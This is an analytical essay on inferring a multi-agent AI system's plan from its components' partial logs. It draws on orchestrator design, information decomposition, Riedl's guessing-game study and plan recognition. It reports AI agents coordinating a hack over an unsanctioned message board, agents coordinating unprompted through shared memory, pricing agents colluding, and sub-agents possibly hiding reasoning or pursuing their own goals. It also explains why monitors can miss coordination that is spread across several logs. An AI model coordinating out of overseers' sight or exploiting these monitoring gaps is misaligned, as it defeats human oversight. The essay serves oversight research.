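# Inferring a multi-agent AI system's overall plan from the partial views of its components

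## Components, plans and what an observer can see

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work together on one task. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads text, calls a tool such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. Companies use these systems for research, programming and office work, partly because several agents can work in parallel and no single agent has to hold all the material. Dividing the work this way makes it harder to tell what the system as a whole is doing, because each agent's record shows only one piece of the work, and the pieces may fit several different plans. This problem has arisen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of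 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A component is any part of the system with its own inputs and outputs, usually one agent. The overall plan is the arrangement of the components' actions towards a result, whether or not any component has it written down. The observer is the person or program trying to infer the plan from outside.

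Suppose a manufacturer runs four AI agents. One collects a supplier's prices and finances, another compares contracts, a third drafts a letter to the supplier, and a fourth books a meeting. All four jobs would make sense whether the manufacturer wanted to choose a supplier, renegotiate an existing contract, or buy the supplier.

### How an orchestrator divides the work

In the most common design one component, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the pieces to other agents, the sub-agents. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe any agent in such a system by four things,

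$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $C$ the context (the background text the agent gets to work from), $T$ the set of tools it can use and $M$ the underlying model. Their orchestrator has only two possible actions. It can delegate, which means filling in the four slots and launching a sub-agent, or it can finish and give the final answer. The sub-agent works from $I$ and $C$ alone, uses only the tools in $T$, and typically returns a short summary of its result, any files it made, and error messages if something failed.

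For the letter-writing agent, $I$ might be "ask this supplier for a meeting about terms", $C$ the supplier's address and a sample of the house style, and $T$ a text editor. The orchestrator does not have to mention in any of the four slots why the manufacturer wants the meeting. A sub-agent can do its job well, and report on it honestly, without any text about the overall objective in its context.

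Orchestrators vary in how much they tell their sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The company's engineers learned this from failures. When early versions of the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent researched the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. An observer watching those three agents could easily have concluded from the duplication that current supply chains mattered most to the plan, when the cause was a vague instruction.

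Even less information passes from a sub-agent back to the orchestrator. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside its own conversation, and only its final message goes back. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing what agents keep in context, works the same way. So does *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, where the orchestrator gets the result without the reasoning behind it. This saves space in the orchestrator's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An orchestrator that read every search result of every sub-agent would soon run out of room.

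By default, sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can launch their own sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation, so the text that reaches the top may be a summary of summaries. *LCM* requires a sub-agent that delegates further to write down which part of the work it is handing off and which part it is keeping. The rule is meant to prevent endless delegation, but it also gives an observer a record of how the task was divided.

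The isolation is incomplete, sometimes deliberately. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with the whole conversation so far. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checked mathematical proofs. A sub-agent in this system has no access to the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can attach a memo that an earlier scouting agent left behind. The scout then influences the later agent's work without messaging it directly, and an observer who reads only messages would miss the link.

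### Partial views

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, a benchmark for cooperating agents, give a formal description that makes the idea of a partial view precise. They write a multi-agent system as

$$\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E} \rangle,$$

an overall goal, a set of agents and a shared environment. Each agent $\mathcal{A}_i$ has an observation function $\mathcal{O}_i$, which delivers some part of the environment's current state together with the messages other agents sent to it in the last round. The agent also has a memory, a function that updates the memory, a function that chooses actions in the environment, and a function that chooses what to communicate. The actions of all the agents together determine the next state of the environment. Under partial observability the functions $\mathcal{O}_i$ differ from agent to agent, and each covers only a local region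 of the whole.

An agent's partial view is whatever its observation function has returned so far, plus what remains in its memory. An outside observer also has an observation function, and their view is not necessarily smaller than an agent's. In the supplier case, a security team might have the tool logs of all four agents, which no single agent has, but lack the memory file the orchestrator works from.

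Pooling partial views is hard even for cooperating agents. One *MASBench* task uses questions that need several linked facts and splits the facts between two agents so that neither can answer alone. The five models tested scored between 26 and 56 out of 100 on overlap with the correct answer when the agents talked freely, and between 33 and 59 with a fixed format for requests and evidence. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from the questions themselves rather than the split. But these agents could ask each other anything, which an observer working from logs afterwards usually can't do.

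### Why the orchestrator does not see everything

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that even the orchestrator may not have the full picture, so reading its transcript (the record of its run) may not be enough to infer the overall plan. They borrow a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, hands a task to an agent, such as an employee, who has information that the principal lacks. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it takes two forms. With hidden information, the principal can't tell what sort of agent it is dealing with, as when a buyer faces the seller of a used car. With hidden action, the principal can't watch what the agent does after taking the job.

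In AI systems, they argue, sub-agents receive task-specific inputs that do not automatically reach the orchestrator. To be fully informed, the orchestrator would have to read every tool call, retrieved document and line of reasoning from every sub-agent, which would require substantial resources. So at any given moment, the orchestrator has not observed some task-relevant information about what a sub-agent received and what it did with it. They attribute this gap to finite context windows, model parameters that are hard to interpret, and reasoning that sub-agents disclose selectively or not at all.

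Some of these sources of asymmetry are easier to overcome than others. Claude Code, for example, saves each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. Until then, an investigator with access to the disk can read what the orchestrator never read. For tool calls, the asymmetry is therefore mostly a matter of resources and attention. It is harder to overcome for computation inside the model, because an investigator can have the numbers without being able to interpret them. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will close the gap, and part of their reply is that if monitoring required no resources, there would be little reason to delegate. That seems right, and it suggests the gap will persist as long as these systems are useful.

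The paper, a position piece, also makes the more contested claim that sub-agents may develop goals of their own and exploit the asymmetry. The asymmetry does not depend on sub-agents having such goals. If the finance agent finds that the supplier is nearly out of cash and its summary reads "accounts attached, liquidity weak", the orchestrator may overlook the fact that matters most in deciding whether to buy the company, even though no agent has deceived it.

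### Plan, objective, outcome, instructions

*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) gives the usual definition of a plan in automated planning: a sequence of actions $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ such that each action is possible once the earlier ones have happened and the last leads to a state that satisfies the goal condition. Many plans can achieve the same goal, and plans for different goals can share a sequence of actions.

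The same work shows that whether an action counts as a plan can depend on whose view one takes. A key lies under a mat. Anne knows this but Bob does not, and the only available action is for Bob to try to take the key from under the mat. This action is a plan from Anne's point of view, because she knows it will succeed, but not from Bob's. A sequence of actions can therefore be a plan for someone looking at the whole system even if the agent carrying it out has no grounds to expect it to work.

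In the supplier case, the overall objective might be to own the supplier. The plan would be to study its accounts, find out what its contracts commit it to, open a friendly correspondence and meet the owners. The instructions are the texts each sub-agent received, and they may mention none of this. The outcome is what actually happens, and the supplier, alarmed by the letter, might offer a ten per cent discount. An observer who inferred the objective from the discount would wrongly conclude that the system had set out to renegotiate.

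### Where the plan can be

Sometimes one component has the whole plan written down. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saved its plan to memory at the start, because the system would cut off earlier text once the context passed 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of a word). An observer who obtains such a file knows most of the overall plan, if the file describes the real plan and is up to date. The lead agent could revise its strategy as results arrived, so an early copy might describe a plan the system had since dropped.

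In other systems the plan is spread over several components. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) models a joint plan as a graph. Each agent starts with all the nodes but only some of the edges, and must predict which edges it lacks and which its partner lacks. Agents may know less than this model assumes. The letter-writing agent, for example, may have no record that anyone is looking at accounts. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* sets out a theory of shared plans that is closer to delegation. The group has a possibly incomplete recipe for the joint action, and the subgroup responsible for a step has the full plan for that step. The other members intend only that the subgroup complete the step by some recipe. No member needs to know all the details, but someone who collected every subgroup's plan would have them.

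The hardest case for an observer is a plan that exists only as a pattern in what the components jointly do. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, produced something of this kind in the laboratory. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving notes. The prompts described the store as part of each agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 by a number it did not have, the digit sum of 659838. Only another agent had received 659838. Each of the two agents saved its own digit sum (34 and 39), looked at the store again, found an entry with the name it needed, and submitted the product, 1326.

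With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, information crossed between agents in all 50 runs. When the researchers deleted the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, it crossed in 1 run out of 50. When they kept the interface but gave each agent a private store, no pair solved its problem. The agents did not invent their goal, since the task texts contained the formula, but no prompt described the exchange that made success possible.

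Markets give another example. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing sellers, and the models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this collusion as arising without explicit human design.

A fair objection is that a pattern is not a plan, and that calling it one encourages observers to mistake coincidences for conspiracies. In the arithmetic experiment, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save results under the same name. One of them read the other's number, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own. A simple count of reads across agents would have counted this as coordination. Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that such reads do not show intent. Their private-store test is a better guide because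 it removes the suspected link and checks whether the joint result disappears.

### What an observer may have to go on

The evidence comes in five main kinds, and observers rarely have all of them.

- Outputs are the finished products, such as the letter or the contract comparison. They are the easiest to obtain and leave out how the agent arrived at them.
- Tool calls are the actions an agent took and the results it got, such as searches, file edits or calendar entries. They show conduct directly, including steps that never reached a summary.
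- Messages include the orchestrator's instructions, the sub-agents' reports and anything the agents pass to each other. Notes in shared files and stores belong here too, even though nobody addressed them to anyone.
- Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. It may mention a purpose outright, but it need not match the process that produced the action.
- Internal activations are the numbers inside the model as it runs. Usually only someone running the model can record them, and they need interpretation before they bear on a plan at all.

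Whatever the evidence, the observer has to weigh how well each candidate aim explains it. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Write $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ for choosing a supplier, renegotiating and buying the company, and $L$ for the discovery of a polite letter that asks for a meeting about terms. Then

$$P(A_i \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid A_i)\,P(A_i)}{\sum_j P(L \mid A_j)\,P(A_j)}.$$

$P(A_i)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave the aim before seeing the letter. $P(L \mid A_i)$ is the likelihood, the probability of such a letter if that were the aim. Suppose the priors are equal and the letter has probability 0.6 under either of the first two aims and 0.3 under a purchase. (The numbers are invented.)

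| Aim | Prior | Probability of the letter | Product | Probability after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Renegotiate | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Buy the company | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The letter makes a purchase less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish choosing a supplier from renegotiating, because it is equally probable under both. A second letter of the same sort would make a purchase even less likely and leave the other two equally likely. Different priors would not help, since an observer who initially thought a choice of supplier twice as likely as a renegotiation would still think so after seeing the letter.

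To tell those two apart, the observer needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other, and in this system it is probably in another agent's files. If the contracts being compared come from rival firms, they suggest that the manufacturer is choosing a supplier; if they are successive versions of its own agreement, they suggest that it is renegotiating. Some evidence separates the possibilities only when the observer looks at two records together, a property called synergy.

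## How much the parts reveal about the whole

Synergy is one of three ways in which two records can bear on the same question, and information theory can measure all three. These measures matter to an observer who has one agent's log and could ask for another, because the second log might repeat the first, add something new, or be necessary to make any sense of the first.

### Mutual information

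If a quantity $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely aims have $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of $Y$ when someone learns $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it equals $H(Y)$ when $X$ settles the value of $Y$ completely.

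For the polite letter to the supplier, let $Y$ be the manufacturer's aim and $X$ indicate whether such a letter turns up. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the formula gives about 0.06 bits, so checking for the letter removes little of the observer's 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

The average can hide differences between outcomes. Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) breaks mutual information down into the average reduction in surprise about each possible value of $Y$. In the supplier case, checking for the letter gives about 0.12 bits if the real aim is a purchase and only 0.03 bits if it is one of the other two aims.

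### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer's main proposal, partial information decomposition, divides what two components $X_1$ and $X_2$ tell about a target $Y$ into four amounts. Redundant information ($R$) is available from either component alone. Each component may also have unique information ($U_1$ or $U_2$) that the other lacks. Synergistic information ($S$) is available only from the two together. The amounts have to satisfy

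$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Suppose the manufacturer is either renegotiating or choosing a supplier, with equal probability, so the aim carries 1 bit of information. At one extreme, both agents' instructions state the aim, which means $X_1 = X_2 = Y$. Either log gives the full bit and the two together give no more, so all the information is redundant. An observer who sees one component knows the aim, and the other log is useful only as a check, for instance if someone may have tampered with the first.

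Suppose instead that two agents each read one contract, from either firm P or firm Q. As before, contracts from the same firm point to a renegotiation, and contracts from different firms point to a choice of supplier.

| First agent's contract | Second agent's contract | Aim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | Renegotiate | 1/4 |
| P | Q | Choose | 1/4 |
| Q | P | Choose | 1/4 |
| Q | Q | Renegotiate | 1/4 |

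This is the exclusive-or function, written $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2$, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. An observer who learns only that the first agent read firm P's contract still thinks the two aims equally likely, as does one who sees only the second agent's log. So $I(X_1;Y) = I(X_2;Y) = 0$ while $I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1$, and all of that one bit is synergistic.

An observer may know exactly which contract an agent read and the reason it gave for reading it, yet still be unable to infer the system's aim. A closer reading of the same log won't help, and the problem gets worse with more components. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use the example of a bit string's parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the aim depended on the parity of ten independent fair bits, one held by each agent, an observer with nine complete logs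 would have zero bits of information about the aim.

Real systems are rarely so evenly balanced, and an observer who knows how a system usually works can do without some of its records. Suppose the observer knows that the second agent handles firm P's contracts nine times out of ten. The first agent's log alone then provides about 0.53 bits, because the observer can guess what the other log contains.

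### Riedl's guessing game

Exclusive-or is easy to build on purpose, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of AI agents produce synergy in their behaviour. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't talk to each other or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many of them there are.

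Binary search, or guessing the midpoint of the range still possible, is the best strategy for a single player but can fail badly for a group. On the project page for the paper, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents and a target of 55. If all of them guess 5, the total is 50, and if all of them guess 6, it is 60, so a group of identical agents will go back and forth between the two. To reach 55, some agents have to guess lower than others, but they have no way to agree on which ones.

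A preliminary round of 7,150 games showed that each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent. For the main experiment Riedl used groups of ten and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is several generations older than the GPT-6 Astra agents in the shared-notes experiment. He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search.
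- The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the personas and also asked each agent to think about what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think or will do.)

All three prompts told every agent that its goal was to help the group reach the mystery number.

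Riedl measured each guess's distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into two bins, low and high. The bin for agent $i$ in round $t$ is $X_{i,t}$. He also sorted the group's error $V_t$, the total minus the target, into two bins. He then applied three tests of how well one round predicts the next.

The pairwise test asks how much two agents' current guesses reveal jointly about the same two agents' next guesses. With $T_{ij,t+1} = (X_{i,t+1}, X_{j,t+1})$ as the target, it splits

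$$I(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t};\, T_{ij,t+1}) = U_i + U_j + R_{ij} + S_{ij}$$

and takes the median of $S_{ij}$ over all 45 pairs. Riedl calls this emergence capacity.

The whole-minus-parts test, his "practical criterion", compares how well the group's error predicts itself with how well the individual guesses predict it:

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

The triplet test starts from $I_3$, the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the group's next error, and subtracts that of the best pair among them:

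$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{\{1,2\}}, I_{\{1,3\}}, I_{\{2,3\}}).$$

A positive $G_3$ means that no pair carries everything the three carry together. Riedl again takes medians, this time over all triplets.

Scores like these come out above zero even for random data, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled versions of the same games. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which breaks the link between an agent and any role it maintains. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which preserves what the agents did in the same round but disrupts the connection between earlier and later rounds. To get the corrected scores below, he subtracted the median block-shuffled score from the observed score.

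### What the groups did

The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups succeeded, but they did change how the groups behaved. Apart from the first row, each entry below is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
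| Whole-minus-parts score above baseline | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Triplet information $I_3$ above baseline | 0.974 | 0.846 | $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Groups under all three prompts show some form of synergy, and the theory-of-mind groups show the weakest signs of it on the first two tests. But they are the only groups in which three agents' guesses reliably predict the group's next error. Riedl interprets this to mean that the plain and persona groups never settle down, while the theory-of-mind prompt makes the group stable. In these stable groups $G_3$ is about zero, so a third agent adds almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the common feedback, which all the agents adjust to because they can't observe each other.

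The agents also developed stable tendencies to guess high or low, more often with personas and most often with the theory-of-mind prompt. One agent cited its experience of herding cattle as a reason for starting near the middle. Synergy and redundancy together predicted success (interaction = 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did alone. This makes sense because a group playing this game needs both a common direction and different contributions.

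Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the whole-minus-parts test at the 5 per cent level, which is fewer than chance alone should produce in a well-calibrated test. The tiny p-values come from pooling hundreds of groups that each show a slight effect in the same direction. The pooled result can be good evidence about groups of this kind in general, but it is of little use to someone investigating a single incident, who has one group and one run.

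Among the other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between 51 and 75 per cent of games, depending on the prompt, while the small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14 per cent. Pooled over all groups, the pairwise test was significant for all four models, but the whole-minus-parts test was not significant for Gemini or the small Llama. Qwen3, a reasoning model, often got stuck in loops trying to reconcile binary search with feedback that made sense only if the other agents were changing their guesses too. Riedl had to add a line to the prompt telling it to repeat its last guess if it re-evaluated more than once.

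### The choice of redundancy measure

The decomposition has four unknown amounts and only three equations. Rearranging them gives

$$S - R = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y),$$

so data alone determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy. A system with none of either and a system with a full bit of both look the same. To get any further, someone has to decide what counts as redundant.

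Williams and Beer's own measure takes the least informative component's contribution for each possible value of the target, then averages these minimums. A simpler one, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. The choice of definition can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the manufacturer will buy the supplier only if its accounts are sound and its contracts are transferable, two independent conditions that each hold half the time. The two facts together provide 0.81 bits of information about the purchase, and each alone provides 0.31. Under minimum mutual information, the synergy is 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through the same logical function with a stricter definition, which counts only what a signal could disclose about the target without revealing anything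 about either component. That definition gives a synergy of 0.31 bits, and both figures are correctly calculated.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping all the amounts non-negative for any number of components. The identity axiom implies that two unrelated components have no redundant information about the pair they form. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the resulting "multiverse" of measures and works out which properties each one has.

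The identity axiom matters for Riedl's pairwise test, where the target is the pair's own next state. If two agents never interact and each keeps repeating its own independent fair bit, their current states together provide 2 bits of information about their joint next state, enough to predict it perfectly. Williams and Beer's measure, which Riedl uses, counts 1 of these bits as redundant and therefore 1 as synergistic. A measure that satisfies the identity axiom would give each agent 1 bit of unique information and find no synergy. A positive pairwise score can therefore come from agents that are consistent but do not coordinate. Shuffling the rounds may not rule this out, because it disrupts each agent's own habits along with any coordination.

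Riedl's appendix includes a stricter and more relevant baseline. He simulated agents that do deterministic binary search and removed what their behaviour would explain. With three bins instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups then showed pairwise synergy ($p = 0.025$, against 0.999 for plain and 0.896 for persona). When he removed only a linear time trend, again with three bins, the plain and persona groups showed it and the theory-of-mind groups did not ($p = 0.991$). Riedl attributes the reversal to sparse data. He may be right, but the finding still depends on which correction one trusts.

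He also reports a check with minimum mutual information, which he calls conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two components, the equation above implies that overestimating redundancy makes the check less conservative, because each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy when the measured quantities are held fixed. The share of groups with significant synergy fell from about 32 to 20 per cent in this check, but he had also changed how he estimated entropy.

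### Short runs and negative scores

Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average, because chance patterns look like real ones. The pairwise test sorts each game into a table of four combinations of current guesses by four combinations of next guesses, which has 16 cells. With three bins instead of two, the table has 81. If two agents guessed high or low at random, ten observations in the 16-cell table would give an average estimate of about 0.7 bits between their current and next guesses, when the true figure is zero. About 23 per cent of the games ended before round ten, so they gave fewer than ten observations.

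To address this, Riedl smooths the estimates by adding half an observation to each cell. The shuffled games also help, because they are as short as the real ones and suffer from a similar bias. But synergy is calculated by subtracting several estimated quantities from each other, so their errors accumulate. When he cut every game off at round ten to make them comparable, the whole-minus-parts test was significant only for the theory-of-mind groups ($p = 0.028$).

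The main advantage of the whole-minus-parts score is that it doesn't require choosing a redundancy measure. According to *Greater than the parts* (2021), criteria of this kind are sufficient to show emergence whichever redundancy function is used. A negative score, however, shows very little. Suppose a group's state consists of two bits that never change. Three agents each hold a copy of the first bit, and the second is the exclusive-or of bits held by two other agents. The group's current state provides 2 bits of information about its next state. The three copies contribute 1 bit each to the sum over parts, and the other two agents contribute nothing. The score is $2 - 3 = -1$, even though the group has 1 bit of synergy.

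The formula subtracts the shared bit three times instead of once, and with more copies the score would fall further. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) describes the score as "synergy minus redundancy" and proposes versions that correct for the repeated subtraction. This limits the score's use to an observer, because agents that work from the same instructions and feedback will have plenty of redundancy, which could easily hide a small amount of coordination that matters.

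The pairwise and triplet tests can also miss information that only larger groups carry. In the ten-agent parity example, no pair or triplet carries any information, so both tests would find nothing. Checking every combination isn't practical, because the number of separate amounts to calculate grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more components.

### The dispute over measuring emergence

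In a position paper published in October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence or synergy in AI are too informal to compare or even to dispute properly. Researchers use these terms when a team of agents outperforms each of its members, when a person with an AI model outperforms either alone, or when a model's abilities do not trace back to any one part. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

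They concede that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look, or which redundancy measure to use. In Riedl's game the parts are agents, but if we treated pairs of agents as parts, some of the synergy would become information that a single part has. Rosas and colleagues had already argued that emergence is always relative to a chosen division of the system.

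The paper is too recent to have drawn a published reply, but it raises and answers several objections itself. One is that plain mutual information is enough, without the decomposition. The paper agrees that researchers should keep using simpler measures, but replies that these mix synergy with redundancy, so researchers need the decomposition to know what a simple measure has picked up. I find this persuasive as an argument for the vocabulary, because an observer who knows only that two logs jointly give 1 bit can't tell whether one of them would have been enough.

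It is less clear that the proposal would make claims comparable. Two teams could study the same agents with different redundancy measures and reach opposite conclusions, as the example of the two agents with constant bits shows. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask anyone claiming synergy to report a second redundancy measure from a different family, the baseline, the sample size and the correction for bias. These details would at least show readers where a disagreement comes from.

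*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence differently, as the appearance of higher-level properties that let one replace a detailed mechanism with a few effective variables. Ten agents that always move together would fit this definition fairly well, since a single number describes them all, yet they would be purely redundant. This definition may be more useful for finding an overall plan, because a plan is also a short description of what many components are doing.

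Synergy doesn't imply a plan either, because it describes how information is spread over the parts. Two bits and a logic gate have as much synergy as the contract readers do. Riedl points out that it also arises in very simple systems, such as basic models of contagion, and warns against reading sophisticated cognition into it.

### From predicting a group to knowing its plan

The targets of Riedl's measures are the group's next error and two agents' next guesses, so none of his numbers measures what an outside observer knows about a plan. The overall objective is the same in all 600 games, which means it has zero entropy across them and no component can carry information about it in the information-theoretic sense. It also appears in every agent's prompt, so anyone who read a single prompt would know it.

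There is an argument that leads from prediction to plans, though it needs a strong premise. Let $P$ be the plan, $X$ the components' present actions and $F$ the group's future. Suppose the present actions are related to the future only through the plan, so that someone who knew the plan could not improve their forecast by also watching the actions. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

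$$I(X;F) \le I(X;P).$$

Components that predict the future well would have to reveal at least that much about the plan.

The premise fails in the guessing game, because "too high" in one round pushes the next guesses down whatever the agents are planning. Any one of the ten identical agents stuck between 50 and 60 is enough to predict all of them perfectly, but the feedback explains this without any plan to alternate. Most working systems have similar feedback. For example, when a programming agent reruns a failed test, its next step is easy to predict from the error message, whether it is fixing a bug or installing a back door.

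A more direct approach would apply Riedl's tools to a different target, the system's overall aim. One could give the manufacturer's four agents a randomly chosen aim in each of several thousand runs, save all the logs, and compute how much each combination of logs reveals about the aim. With four agents there are only 15 combinations. The results would show which logs suffice alone and which an investigator needs to read together. They would still be associations. Finding out which component affected the outcome would require interventions, such as rerunning the system with one component changed.

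Even then, the figures would apply to an observer who knows how probable each log is under each aim. Rosas and colleagues similarly assume an experimenter with enough data to describe the system's statistics accurately. Someone investigating a single incident doesn't have thousands of runs with known aims, so they have to get those probabilities another way, usually by making assumptions about how an agent with a given goal would act.

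## Inferring one agent's goal from its actions

An observer can assume that an agent tends to pursue its goals efficiently. An agent that wants to renegotiate a contract has little reason to collect the supplier's audited accounts, so an observer who sees it do this should suspect another aim. Researchers in plan recognition, the inference of an agent's goal and intended steps from its observed actions, have turned this assumption into a calculation. The calculation is easiest to follow when a single agent does all the work.

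### From plan libraries to planners

Early plan recognition programs relied on a plan library, a handwritten collection of ways to achieve each goal. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 2013) describes a method from 1994 that converts such plans into a belief network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Its example is a military reconnaissance task in which two agents take turns moving and keeping watch. The network has a variable for each goal, each action and each condition that makes a plan useful, such as an enemy nearby. Other variables account for the chance that the observer has misread an action. When an observer sees the other agent heading for a grove of trees, it enters this into the network and gets updated probabilities for the agent's goals and next steps.

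The plans did not come with probabilities, so someone had to estimate them, calculate them from counts of past runs, or treat the alternatives as equally likely. The library also had to contain the plan the agent was using. If the agent pursued two goals at once, its plan might not be a simple combination of the library's plans for each goal. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), the number of possible plans often grows exponentially when actions form complex hierarchies.

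*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the plan library with a description of the available actions. The description includes what must be true before each action, what the action changes and a numerical weight, such as the distance moved. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then produce plans for any goal. The observer keeps a goal only if at least one of the plans with the lowest total weight for that goal contains the observed actions in the right order, with gaps allowed. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and at least one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

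This method can also use the old plan libraries. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* shows that a modern planner can easily handle standard libraries once someone has translated them into planning problems. The method's main weakness is that a single wasted step can rule out the true goal.

### The cost-difference calculation

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. The observer lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior. For each goal $G$ and observed sequence of actions $O$, a planner then solves two problems. It finds $c(G,O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that contains $O$, and $c(G,\bar O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference is

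$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O).$$

A negative difference means that avoiding the observed actions would have made the goal more expensive. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the odds of seeing $O$ fall exponentially as the difference grows:

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\Delta(G,O)}.$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta(G,O)}},$$

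and Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior. The constant $\beta$ expresses how strongly the agent favours cheap plans. In practice it is a setting that the observer tunes to how well they think the agent plans, as *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) explains. At $\beta = 0$, every likelihood is one half and the observer learns nothing.

Suppose one agent handles the whole supplier task, and the observer sees it request the supplier's audited accounts. Getting the accounts takes three steps: requesting them, signing a confidentiality agreement and reading what arrives. If the aim is a purchase, avoiding the request would add two steps, because the agent would have to piece the finances together from other sources. If the aim is to choose a supplier, getting the accounts is one of two ways to check that a firm is sound, and both take the same number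 of steps. If the aim is to renegotiate, the three steps are wasted. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, these invented step counts give the following result.

| Aim | Cheapest plan with the request | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the company | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Choose a supplier | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Renegotiate | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

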